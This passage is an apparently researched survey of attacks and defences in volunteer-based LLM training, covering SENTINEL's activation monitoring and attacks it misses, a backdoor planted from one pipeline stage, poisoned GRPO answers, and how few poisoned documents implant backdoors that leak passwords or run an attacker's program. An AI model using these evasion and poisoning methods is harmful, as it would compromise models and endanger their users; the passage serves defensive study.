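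The main drawback of the defence is that peers calculate every layer twice, which Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate halves the speed of training. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, also mentions the extra GPU memory the defence needs. Memory may be the more serious problem for volunteers, who split the model into stages because it does not fit on their machines.

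### How SENTINEL checks a peer without repeating its work

SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether the numbers a peer sends look statistically normal. Trusted machines called *verifiers* sit between the stages, and every activation and activation gradient passes through one of them. These messages all pass through SWARM's trainers already, so the trainers can serve as verifiers. Peers run the trainers in the original SWARM, but with SENTINEL the operator must run them. Trainers don't need a GPU, and Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that one costs about $0.15 an hour at Amazon's cloud prices, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains one stage of a 4-billion-weight model.

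For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations,

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · h̄(t),

where h̄(t) is the average over the stage's peers in step t. It keeps a second running average for the gradients. In most tests β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. An honest peer's activations need not be close to m, because texts differ, but their distance from m should stay within a steady range.

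This average has to include earlier steps. In one test, attackers sent outdated activations and the verifiers compared each peer only with the current step's average. About 77% of the peers the verifiers banned were honest, and the loss ended at 6.25 instead of 3.83.

SENTINEL measures the distance in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding entries.
- The normalised Euclidean distance averages the squared gaps after rescaling both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it responds to a changed pattern but not to a change of scale.
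- The sign flip ratio is the share of entries with opposite signs.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both vectors onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed.

If the running average is (1, −1, 1, 0.5) and a peer sends (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), the mean absolute difference is 0.625 and the sign flip ratio is one in four. The verifier flags a peer if any of the four distances is out of range. In a test with many kinds of attack, the loss stayed at 3.83 when the verifier used all four distances and at 3.88 when it used only the mean absolute difference. The loss rose above 6 when the verifier used any one of the other three alone.

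To set the range, the verifier records the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps. It flags a new distance that differs from their median by more than k times their interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the median is 1.0, the percentiles are 0.9 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, it accepts distances from 0.7 to 1.3. It adjusts k during training so that very few of the recorded distances would have been out of range. If more than half of a stage's peers are out of range at once, it treats this as a change in training itself and clears them all.

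The verifiers also coordinate to avoid blaming honest peers for errors from earlier stages. When a verifier flags a batch after stage 4, for example, it alerts the verifiers at later stages. They mark the batch as tainted, exclude it from their statistics and do not count its anomalies against their own peers. In the backward pass, they replace the batch's gradients with the running average, so the peers can update their weights without using corrupted values. None of this is visible to the peers. If the corruption starts in the backward pass, the verifiers do the same for the stages that the gradients have yet to reach.

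Each violation that the verifiers flag adds one to a peer's counter, and SENTINEL bans the peer when the counter reaches five. The counter drops by one after 100 clean steps in a row, which protects honest peers that occasionally receive unusual text. SENTINEL bans a peer immediately if its distance is 100 times beyond the threshold. An attacker could stay in the run indefinitely by cheating once every 101 steps, although the verifiers would still replace the gradients each time they flagged it.

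### A theorem with a gap, and a lemma about majorities

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for SENTINEL with a fixed threshold, provided that fewer than half of the peers in every stage are malicious. Informally, training ends near a point where the gradient is zero, and the remaining error is proportional to the threshold. This is because attackers who escape detection can make only small changes, which do limited damage.

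The bound may be very loose, because it includes a factor for how much the later stages can together enlarge an error. If 12 later stages could each double the error, the factor would be 4,096. The theorem covers gradient descent with momentum, whereas the experiments used AdamW and moving thresholds.

The proof also has a more basic gap. It shows that a small enough change always escapes detection, then assumes that every change that escapes is small. This doesn't follow, because a large change can leave the distance to the running average unchanged. For example, if the average is close to zero, flipping a vector's sign changes all its entries but barely changes its distance from the average.

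A separate lemma gives conditions under which every stage has an honest majority. If the operator assigns peers at random to p stages with d peers each, every stage has fewer than d/2 malicious peers with probability at least 1 − ε, as long as the total number b of malicious peers satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε)).

For 50 peers in each of 5 stages and a 5% risk, the limit is 125 − 5 · √(25 · ln 100), or about 71 of the 250 peers. For 8 peers in each of 16 stages, the grid in most of SENTINEL's tests, the limit at the same risk is 64 − 16 · √(4 · ln 320), or about −13. Because this limit is negative, there is no guarantee for any number of attackers.

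The lemma gives no limit for the smaller grid because it relies on a general inequality that is loose for small groups. Calculating the probabilities directly gives a limit of about 11 malicious peers among the 128, or 9%. The experiments had far more malicious peers, but Dolatabadi and colleagues placed exactly two or three in each stage of eight, so every stage had an honest majority. If each peer instead had a one in four chance of being malicious, at least one of the 16 stages would lack an honest majority about 86% of the time.

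Random assignment is hard to ensure in SWARM because peers move to whichever stage is busiest. An attacker could gather its peers in a single stage, where it would need far fewer of them to form a majority.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

The main tests trained a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion weights for 5,000 steps, with 128 peers simulated on a few multi-GPU servers. A quarter of the peers in each stage were malicious, and about a quarter of those began attacking at the same time. The peers holding the first layer and the last two were always honest, and all peers were honest during the first 1,000 steps. The table gives some of the results for C4, a large collection of web text.

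| What malicious peers falsify | How | Share of them caught | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 3.821 | 3.819 |
| Activations | Send only zeros | 100% | 11.761 | 3.809 |
| Activations | Send values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.675 | 3.841 |
| Activations | Send noise with a normal mean and spread | 100% | 7.682 | 3.826 |
| Activations | Add noise to the true values | 92% | 3.892 | 3.830 |
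| Gradients | Send values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.157 | 3.826 |
| Gradients | Send noise with a normal mean and spread | 79% | 4.176 | 3.943 |
| Gradients | Reverse every sign | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients | Reverse 1% of the signs | 0% | 3.982 | 3.990 |

SENTINEL caught every malicious peer in 11 of the 12 attacks that used false activations, in most cases after about six steps, and kept the loss within about 0.02 of normal. Without it, a few peers that sent zeros raised the loss to 11.76, the same as a Llama 3 model guessing every token at random. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks, the method BTARD relies on, as too slow for a pipeline because some of these attacks do their damage so quickly.

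On C4 and FineWeb, another collection of web text, it caught none of the peers that reversed the signs of gradients. On a third dataset, OpenWebText, it caught 17% of the peers that reversed 1% of the signs, but 88% of the peers it banned in that test were honest. The gap in the theorem likely explains these failures. Gradients between stages probably average almost zero, so reversing some of their signs hardly changes any of the four distances.

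Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks that escape detection have a negligible effect on training. That is hard to accept for sign reversals, which raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99 and so increased perplexity by 19%, from about 46 to 54. SENTINEL did not reduce this increase, so an attacker who had read the results would choose sign reversal.

In other tests, three of the eight peers in each stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen attack. SENTINEL caught 87–92% of the malicious peers, and the loss stayed within 0.013 of normal. Between 8% and 18% of the peers it banned were honest. Results were similar over 30,000 steps when half the peers in each stage were malicious but only one started an attack at a time.

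The largest model had 4 billion weights and was trained by 176 peers, and the malicious ones attacked only activations. SENTINEL caught 69% of them, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67, which means about 5% higher perplexity. The run lasted 5,000 steps of 96 sequences, or about 490 million tokens. That is one token for every eight weights, so the run covered only the very beginning of training.

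In a model with 1.2 billion weights, SENTINEL caught none of the peers that added noise to their activations or gradients, although it had caught 92% and 100% of them, respectively, in the 0.6-billion-weight model. The noise in the gradients raised the loss from 3.72 to 3.81. When peers sent outdated activations, SENTINEL caught them all but banned even more honest peers. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they did little tuning for this model. They chose SENTINEL's settings for each set-up through preliminary experiments, whereas the operator of a real run would have to choose them without knowing what attackers will do.

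### Coordinated and informed attackers

In most of these tests, the attackers did not all attack at the same time. Dolatabadi and colleagues varied how many did so in a separate experiment, where three of the eight peers in each stage were malicious and sent noise with a normal mean and spread instead of activations. SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious peers attacked at the same time. Above that, it banned many more honest peers. Gorbunov and colleagues' test of BTARD was harsher in this respect, because all seven attackers began in the same step.

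Another experiment used attackers that knew how SENTINEL works. They kept their own running average with the same β and sent an old version of it, shifted towards a fixed target with a little noise added. SENTINEL caught all of them without banning any other peers. The final loss was 3.84 when the attackers sent false activations and 3.82 when they sent false gradients, compared with 7.78 without a defence.

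This attack is probably easier to catch than it sounds, because a vector close to the running average lacks the normal variation between texts, and SENTINEL flags distances that are too small as well as too large. A more careful attacker would start from its true activations and add the largest change that keeps all four distances in range. It could also try to widen that range gradually, since the verifier sets the range from recently accepted distances. Three malicious peers among eight could supply the whole top quarter of those distances. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested neither strategy.

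### A test on separate machines

Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SENTINEL inside SWARM on 128 separate cloud machines, with 32 trainers as verifiers. In each stage that was open to attackers, three of the eight peers were malicious. Over 2,500 steps, SENTINEL caught 75% of the malicious peers when they attacked only gradients, and 67% when they attacked activations too. It banned no honest peers. Training continued normally, but the same attacks disrupted it when there was no defence.

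A malicious peer that escapes detection can do more harm under SWARM's random routing than in a fixed grid, where it affects only the peers in its own pipeline. Random routing eventually sends it batches from every trainer, so it can distort all their running averages, and the trainers may then accuse all the honest peers in that stage. This did not happen in the test, but Dolatabadi and colleagues identify it as a problem for future work.

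The trainers also share their violation counts through the distributed hash table, which is stored on the peers' own machines. The operator would therefore have to prevent peers from forging or changing these counts.

### How much must the operator supply?

SENTINEL replaces trust in other volunteers with trust in the operator, whose verifiers handle all traffic between stages. In the main tests, one batch of 96 sequences would produce about 200 MB of activations at each boundary between stages if sent as 16-bit numbers, and the same amount of gradients. Over 15 boundaries, that is about 6 GB per step. Dolatabadi and colleagues see no bottleneck, because SWARM's trainers carry this traffic anyway and an operator can run many trainers. In the test on separate machines, they also compressed the traffic by 96%.

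Having honest peers run the first and last layers costs more, because those layers need GPUs. Dolatabadi and colleagues require this because a peer that handles the text or computes the loss could corrupt training without sending anything that looks unusual. In the main tests, these layers took up three of the 16 stages, so the operator or people it trusts would have to run 24 of the 128 machines. The share can be larger when a model has fewer stages. Pluralis-8B, for example, is split into seven stages, so the first and last alone make up two sevenths of the total.

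During the warm-up, the verifiers estimate which distances are normal. SENTINEL banned too many honest peers when Dolatabadi and colleagues started checking before about step 1,000. A thousand steps are a small part of a long run, but during them the operator needs enough trusted machines to hold the whole model. In their example, the operator starts a 40-layer model on 40 of its own machines, and volunteers later add 280 more. The operator keeps its own 40 running in case volunteers leave. It therefore owns enough hardware to train the whole model alone, and the volunteers make training up to eight times as fast.

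SENTINEL covers only what passes between stages. A peer can send correct activations and then falsify its weight gradients when its stage averages them, so the run needs robust aggregation or another defence for that step. Dolatabadi and colleagues also did not test SENTINEL against backdoors, such as the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single middle stage.

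## Experiments on hidden backdoors

Across more than 75 attack set-ups, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that SENTINEL tended to miss attacks that raised the loss only a little. However, the loss is a poor measure of the harm a backdoor does. If a trigger appears in one document in a million, and an attack raises the loss on those documents from 3 to 12, the average loss rises by 0.000009, far less than the normal variation between batches.

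Attackers planting a backdoor can also make small changes over a long period, because the backdoor doesn't have to work until training has ended. Attackers who want to ruin a run, by contrast, must do damage faster than the honest peers repair it.

### A backdoor from one stage of four

Ersoy and colleagues tested how much an attacker can do by controlling a single middle stage of a pipeline. They split a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage, so it saw neither the model's input text nor its output text.

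Before the joint training began, the attacker took the public model that would be fine-tuned and trained only its own stage, so that the model would answer harmful requests if the prompt contained a trigger word and refuse them otherwise. It then recorded how the stage's weights had changed. During the joint training, it did its normal work and also added this change to the stage's weights in small portions.

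After fine-tuning without an attack, the model gave safe answers to 80% of harmful prompts, as judged by a second model. After the attack, it gave safe answers to only 6% when the prompt included the trigger. The loss on held-out finance conversations was almost the same with and without the attack. Lu and colleagues' earlier attacks on pipelines, by contrast, raised perplexity so much that anyone watching the run would have noticed.

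Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start of fine-tuning. Adding the change gradually therefore made the backdoor more durable as well as harder to detect.

The attack was easier because the attacker knew the starting model and which layers it would hold. The starting model is hard to hide in an open run, because peers need its weights to do their work. An attacker that doesn't know its layers in advance can prepare a change for each possible set, though this takes extra work. The method suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, where there is no finished model to prepare with, although an attacker might be able to use a copy saved late in the run.

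The other condition is that each stage had only one holder, so the attacker's weights went into the finished model unchanged. In a run like Pluralis-8B, where peers average their copies of a stage, averaging with seven honest copies would shrink each portion to an eighth of its size. The attacker could send portions eight times as large, but a robust averaging rule could then compare them with the seven honest copies. Ersoy and colleagues tested neither this dilution nor any defence, so the experiment shows that one stage is enough to hold a backdoor, but not that one of several holders could put it there.

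### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Peers can also spread unwanted behaviour through text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Peers can divide this work with little communication because they only need to exchange the answers. Each peer then updates its own copy of the model from everyone's answers.

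Blagoev and colleagues attacked a common version of this method called GRPO. It compares each answer with the others for the same prompt by computing

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose three of 12 answers come from an attacker and are correct, while the nine honest ones are wrong. With scores of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the attacker's answers. Training then makes every word in them more likely by this same factor, including any words the attacker has added that have nothing to do with the solution.

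If a share p of the answers is poisoned and all the others are wrong, the total push is A · p, or √(p(1 − p)). It peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are poisoned, but is already 0.43 when a quarter are. The attack weakens as honest models improve, because the attacker's correct answers then stand out less.

In the main tests, one of four peers was malicious and each model had 1.5 billion weights. The attacker tried to teach the honest peers' models four behaviours while they learned to solve maths problems in words or in code. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, honest peers run each answer through their own copy of the model and reject it if any word fragment is not among the 50 most likely at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-weight model checks whether each answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content.

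| What the attacker teaches | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with an irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Load an outside code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Claim that 2 + 2 = 5 | Success rate of about 90% | Did not stop it | Stopped it after about 50 iterations |
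| Reason at needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The probability check failed on false arithmetic because "5" is a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =", even for an honest model. It failed on long answers because the attacker had the model itself write many answers and submitted the longest correct ones. The judge could not distinguish these from honest answers that happened to be long. A length limit would help, but it would have to suit the task.

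The judge accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.75% of those with the irrelevant phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions. A larger judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of the honest solutions, but also 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. When each model judged incoming answers itself, it ended up accepting everything, because training rewarded it for high-scoring answers and never for rejecting malicious ones.

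Most of these habits appear without a trigger and are visible to anyone who reads the answers, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense. The false arithmetic comes closest to one, because it appears only in problems that require adding or multiplying two and two. The code library could become a hidden danger if its owner added harmful functions after people started using the model.

The attackers did not know about the defences. An attacker that knew about them could write answers to mislead the judge, which has to read them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stronger check for peers with identical models. If each peer published the seed it used to generate its answers, and all machines rounded numbers in the same way, the other peers could repeat the generation exactly. They did not build this check, and it is doubtful that volunteers' mixed hardware could provide the exact arithmetic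 it needs.

The attack's success also depended on whether peers answered the same prompts. When they did, the attack failed if only a very small share of peers was malicious. But the false arithmetic spread almost as well with fewer attackers when each peer chose its own prompts, because a malicious peer then supplied every answer in its group, with no honest answers to compete against.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

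An attacker who can choose training text can plant a backdoor without falsifying any calculation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

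The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text according to Anthropic. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

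Teaching a model to write gibberish is easy, but two later studies needed more examples to make models that can operate a computer run a harmful command. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model to send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining text and then trained the models further on clean data. The models learned to download and run an attacker's program when a request contained a certain kind of file path.

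| Study | Where the poison was | Too little | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, up to 13 billion weights | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually about 1,000 examples |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion weights | 250 documents | 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 short documents |

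Comparing document counts overstates the gap between the two pretraining studies, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens. In one run they used 2,500 documents, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250. The trigger in that run was a rare string of characters, and the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a file path as the trigger, it did so for about 93% of prompts, and a single attempt succeeded about half the time. They did not test the file-path trigger at this model size with any amount between 250 documents and 0.1%, so the amount needed could lie anywhere in that range.

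These studies simulate outsiders who put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Anthropic points out that such attackers struggle mainly to get their text into the training data, and much less with the number of examples. Volunteers who choose their own data don't have this problem. At Covenant-72B's settings, a peer processes about 11.8 million tokens per round, so Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up less than 4% of one peer's data in a single round. If 20 peers contribute equally, one of them could even poison 0.1% of all the training text by poisoning 2% of its own text throughout the run.

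How far these counts of poisoned documents apply to volunteer training depends on how peers combine their work. If they average full gradients at every step, a poisoned example has the same effect on the average whether it comes from a shared dataset or one peer's private files, so the results should apply almost directly. If peers train alone for 30 steps and send only their largest changes, compression might discard the poison, or the poison might build up in the error-feedback buffer until the peer sends it. Souly and colleagues also found that planting a backdoor takes more poisoned examples when many of them fall in the same batch, possibly because the model has to train on them in many separate steps. An attacker who put all the poison into one round might therefore need more than 250 documents.

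### Removing or finding a backdoor afterwards

Further training on clean data is one remedy for a backdoor, but its results vary. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

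In Hu and colleagues' study, the backdoor survived all three stages of clean post-training. In the model with 4 billion weights, its success rate in 32 attempts was 92% after the first stage and 93% after the last. Smaller models were less vulnerable, with final rates of 13% at 0.6 billion weights and 52% at 1.7 billion. Four billion weights is still small for a language model, so this trend may not continue in larger ones.

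A backdoor that seems to have gone may only be inactive. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Clean training on human preferences then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. When they also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor returned. In one version of the training, neither set of poisoned data had much effect alone, but together they produced a strong backdoor in every model except the smallest. The strongest results used the same trigger at both stages, which suggests a single attacker or several that coordinate.

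These experiments took place on one organisation's machines. They suggest that when volunteers train a model, testing it after each phase could miss an attack spread over two phases, especially if different peers take part in each.

Checks on the finished model can help if the backdoor leads to a visible action. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines every command before it runs. In their test, where every malicious command was the same, it caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. They could also detect the backdoor by comparing the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. The operator of a volunteer run would have to repeat the training without the malicious peers to get such a model, which would defeat the purpose of using volunteers. Ordinary safety benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean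 ones.

### Four defences against a backdoor

There is no strong direct evidence that any of the main defences against disruption also works against backdoors. The table separates related experiments from conclusions based only on how each defence works.

| Defence | Basis for judging it | Expected result against a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation, as in BTARD | Inference | Finds false gradients whatever their purpose, but not poison in the public data |
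| Clipping and other robust averaging | A related test with a harmless watermark; otherwise inference | Limits large pushes but lets small, steady ones through |
| Loss scoring, as in Gauntlet | A related test with a different filter; otherwise inference | Misses behaviour that ordinary text does not reveal |
| Activation monitoring, as in SENTINEL | Inference | Misses changes that hardly affect activations on ordinary text |

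Recomputation should work best because it exposes any false gradient, whatever its effect, and prevents peers from adding their own text. However, if someone has already poisoned the public dataset, validators will reproduce the poisoned gradients and approve them.

An attacker in BTARD's 16-peer tests could still expect to send about 27 false gradients before its ban. In the language-model test, each peer processed 256 examples per step, so 27 false gradients could come from about 6,900 poisoned examples. Clipping would reduce their effect, and later clean training might erase it. An attacker that waited until the last few steps would avoid most of that clean training. The operator could have validators check every gradient near the end of the run, which would roughly double the computing needed for those steps.

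Lu and colleagues' method of duplicating each pipeline stage's layers might expose an attack like Ersoy and colleagues', because the altered stage would give different outputs from its copy. This would work only if the peer holding the copy calculates its weight updates independently, because accepting new weights from the attacker would copy the backdoor too.

Clipping is likely to be much less effective against a hidden backdoor, because the attacker's gradient may look no more unusual than an honest one. If ten of a peer's 256 examples are poisoned, the other 246 still supply most of its gradient. In the closest experiment, Huang and colleagues' watermark survived RandEigen, a stronger filter than clipping. This result supports the concern but doesn't settle it, because a watermark is harmless and may be easier to plant than a complex behaviour. Clipping could not have helped in Ersoy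 and colleagues' experiment, because the stage had only one holder and there were no other copies to average.

Pallakonda and colleagues' results suggest that training loss is a poor indicator of whether a backdoor works. They trained four models on the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples and changed only the random seed. The final training losses differed by at most 0.007, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. That loss included the poisoned examples. Gauntlet's validator measures loss on text that almost certainly contains no trigger, so its scores are even less likely to reveal a backdoor. Standard benchmarks are no better at detecting one. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5%, and the clean one scored 58.3%. Tang and colleagues' attack also usually got past a server's performance checks, although those checks differed from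 Gauntlet's.

Activation monitoring was designed to catch a different kind of attack, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call training interruption. SENTINEL checks for activations that suddenly depart from a running average, and a backdoor added in small portions would move that average along with it. At SENTINEL's usual setting, values more than 25 steps old make up only about 7% of the average for activations, so the verifier would soon treat each change as normal. If only one peer held the stage, as in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the average would consist entirely of the attacker's own activations. Honest copies of the stage would give the verifier a better reference, but only for the text processed during training. The finance conversations were unlikely to contain the trigger, so the activations that differ most would probably never have reached a verifier.

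## Telling broken hardware and slow links from malice

All the defences described so far ignore or remove peers whose work looks wrong, but a peer can send wrong work without meaning to. Its machine may crash halfway through a step, its connection may deliver an update too late, or it may rejoin with weights that are hours out of date. Its processor may miscalculate without raising an error, or round numbers differently from other peers' processors. In a run with few attackers, faults like these will probably cause most alarms.

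### How often machines fail

The best measurements come from data centres, where operators log every interruption. Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024 is the usual reference. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the interruption rate for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, where hardware caused 78% of interruptions. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 63 servers. The table compares these measurements with those from the volunteers in the Pluralis-8B run.

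| Run | Events | Rate per 1,000 machines per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, about 2,000 servers | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job, about 4,000 servers | Interruptions | 2.3 |
| Lablup's cluster, 63 servers | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |
| Pluralis-8B, about 61 contributors at a time | 607 departures in about five weeks | About 280 |

The volunteers' rate is around a hundred times higher, but it includes people who left because they wanted to use their computers themselves. The operator usually cannot tell these departures from crashes.

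Restarting the software on the same hardware fixes many failures. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting resolved 22.7% and 73% of failures. But a few machines fail repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, and some of these servers were merely slow. A single failure is therefore weak evidence against a machine, much weaker than repeated failures.

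### When a chip returns the wrong number

*Silent data corruption* is a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without an error message. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, versus one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. At that rate, a run with 330 volunteer cards would have a 28% chance of including at least one faulty card. The true chance may be higher, because most volunteers don't screen their hardware as cloud providers do.

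Numerical errors and silent corruption are hard to trace, even for Meta. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, they caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

Most silent faults do less visible damage. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They ran the same training on each one and on a healthy machine, using software that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length. In pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical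 to that on the healthy one, although the weights gradually drifted apart. Fine-tuning usually went well too, but on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model's accuracy was zero instead of 91%.

The faults were also intermittent. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift. Another made errors in every step when Ma and colleagues compared gradients once per step, but hardly any when they compared results after each part of every layer, probably because the pauses reduced the load on the chip. A volunteer who tests a suspect card afterwards may therefore find nothing wrong with it. A validator that recomputes a gradient avoids this problem because it checks a result the card produced under normal load. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums, which take less computation, but found them unreliable and concluded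 that recomputation may be the best way to detect these errors.

Monitoring the loss can miss the most harmful faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in two small language models during training. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives each word when processing another, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting harm of any faults in the forward pass. Errors in most other parts caused a larger jump in the loss, which later training corrected.

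Under their remedy, each machine calculates its queries and keys twice and monitors the other layers for unusual changes in size. With a further adjustment to protect gradients, this slows training by 2–7%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) instead proposes looking for suspicious weight updates and repeating the latest step when one appears. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. An honest volunteer could run either check and fix an error before anyone else sees it. Neither would stop a malicious peer, which controls its own machine and can skip the check or falsify its result.

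### Why two honest machines can disagree

Healthy machines can also give different answers, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics cards split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different card models split them differently.

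*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of numerical differences between processors. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different numbers on different makes of processor.

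These differences are usually confined to the last digits, but that is enough to make an honest peer fail BTARD's hash comparison.

One remedy is to compare the numbers themselves and accept small differences. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out that any such threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. A threshold also lets attackers add small errors that build up over time. If rounding errors are independent from step to step, they partly cancel, and after 10,000 steps their sum is only about 100 times as large as a single error. An attacker that adds the largest accepted error in the same direction at every step accumulates 10,000 times that error. A threshold loose enough to accept results from the worst machine in Ma and colleagues' study would let an attacker add an error of 5% of the gradient's length at every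 step.

### Making every machine round the same way

The other remedy is to make all machines do the same operations in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that does this. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps lets a graphics card work on many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. The results then match bit for bit, though the card can no longer use its fastest methods.

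| Task | Hardware | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | Nvidia A100, 40 GB | 1.7 times |
| The same | Nvidia T4, 16 GB | 4.7 times |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights | Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 2.3 times |
| Pretraining OPEN-1B | 48 Nvidia H100s | 5.2 times |

The first three figures come from Arun and colleagues, who compared RepOps with ordinary software at 32-bit precision. The last comes from Donaghy and colleagues and is more realistic, because they compared a complete pretraining run with well-optimised 16-bit software. Their model, OPEN-1B, has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 8-bit integers for much of its arithmetic to limit the slowdown. On a single server, repeatable 16-bit arithmetic was 12 times slower than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Hashing the model's state after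 every step raised the total slowdown from 5.2 to 6.7 times, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that increase.

In return, anyone can replay a single step of the run on a home computer and check that it used the declared data, which would expose a peer that had secretly added poisoned text. But the run took place on rented servers in a data centre. If volunteers' computers slowed by the same factor, 1,000 of them would train about as fast as 200 do with ordinary software. BTARD's checks took only a sixteenth of the computing power in its main tests, so the exact arithmetic they need could slow training far more than the checks do.

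Arun and colleagues use exact arithmetic to settle disputes with little recomputation. Suppose two machines run the same 8,000 training steps and report different final hashes. Each also sends hashes of 20 intermediate states, 400 steps apart, and a referee finds the first one that differs. The machines rerun the 400 steps leading to that state with a hash every 20 steps, then rerun the 20 steps in which they first disagree with a hash after every step. Repeating these 420 steps, about 5% of the work, identifies the exact step where they diverged. The machines then compare hashes for each operation in that step, and the referee recalculates at most one operation to determine which machine is wrong. This proves that a result is false, but the referee can't tell whether a faulty card or a malicious peer produced it.

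### False alarms among 1,000 peers

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 peers in a run are malicious, and a test catches 90% of malicious peers but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags nine of the malicious peers and about ten of the 990 honest ones, so a flagged peer is slightly more likely to be honest than malicious. If only one peer were malicious, about 11 in 12 flagged peers would be honest.

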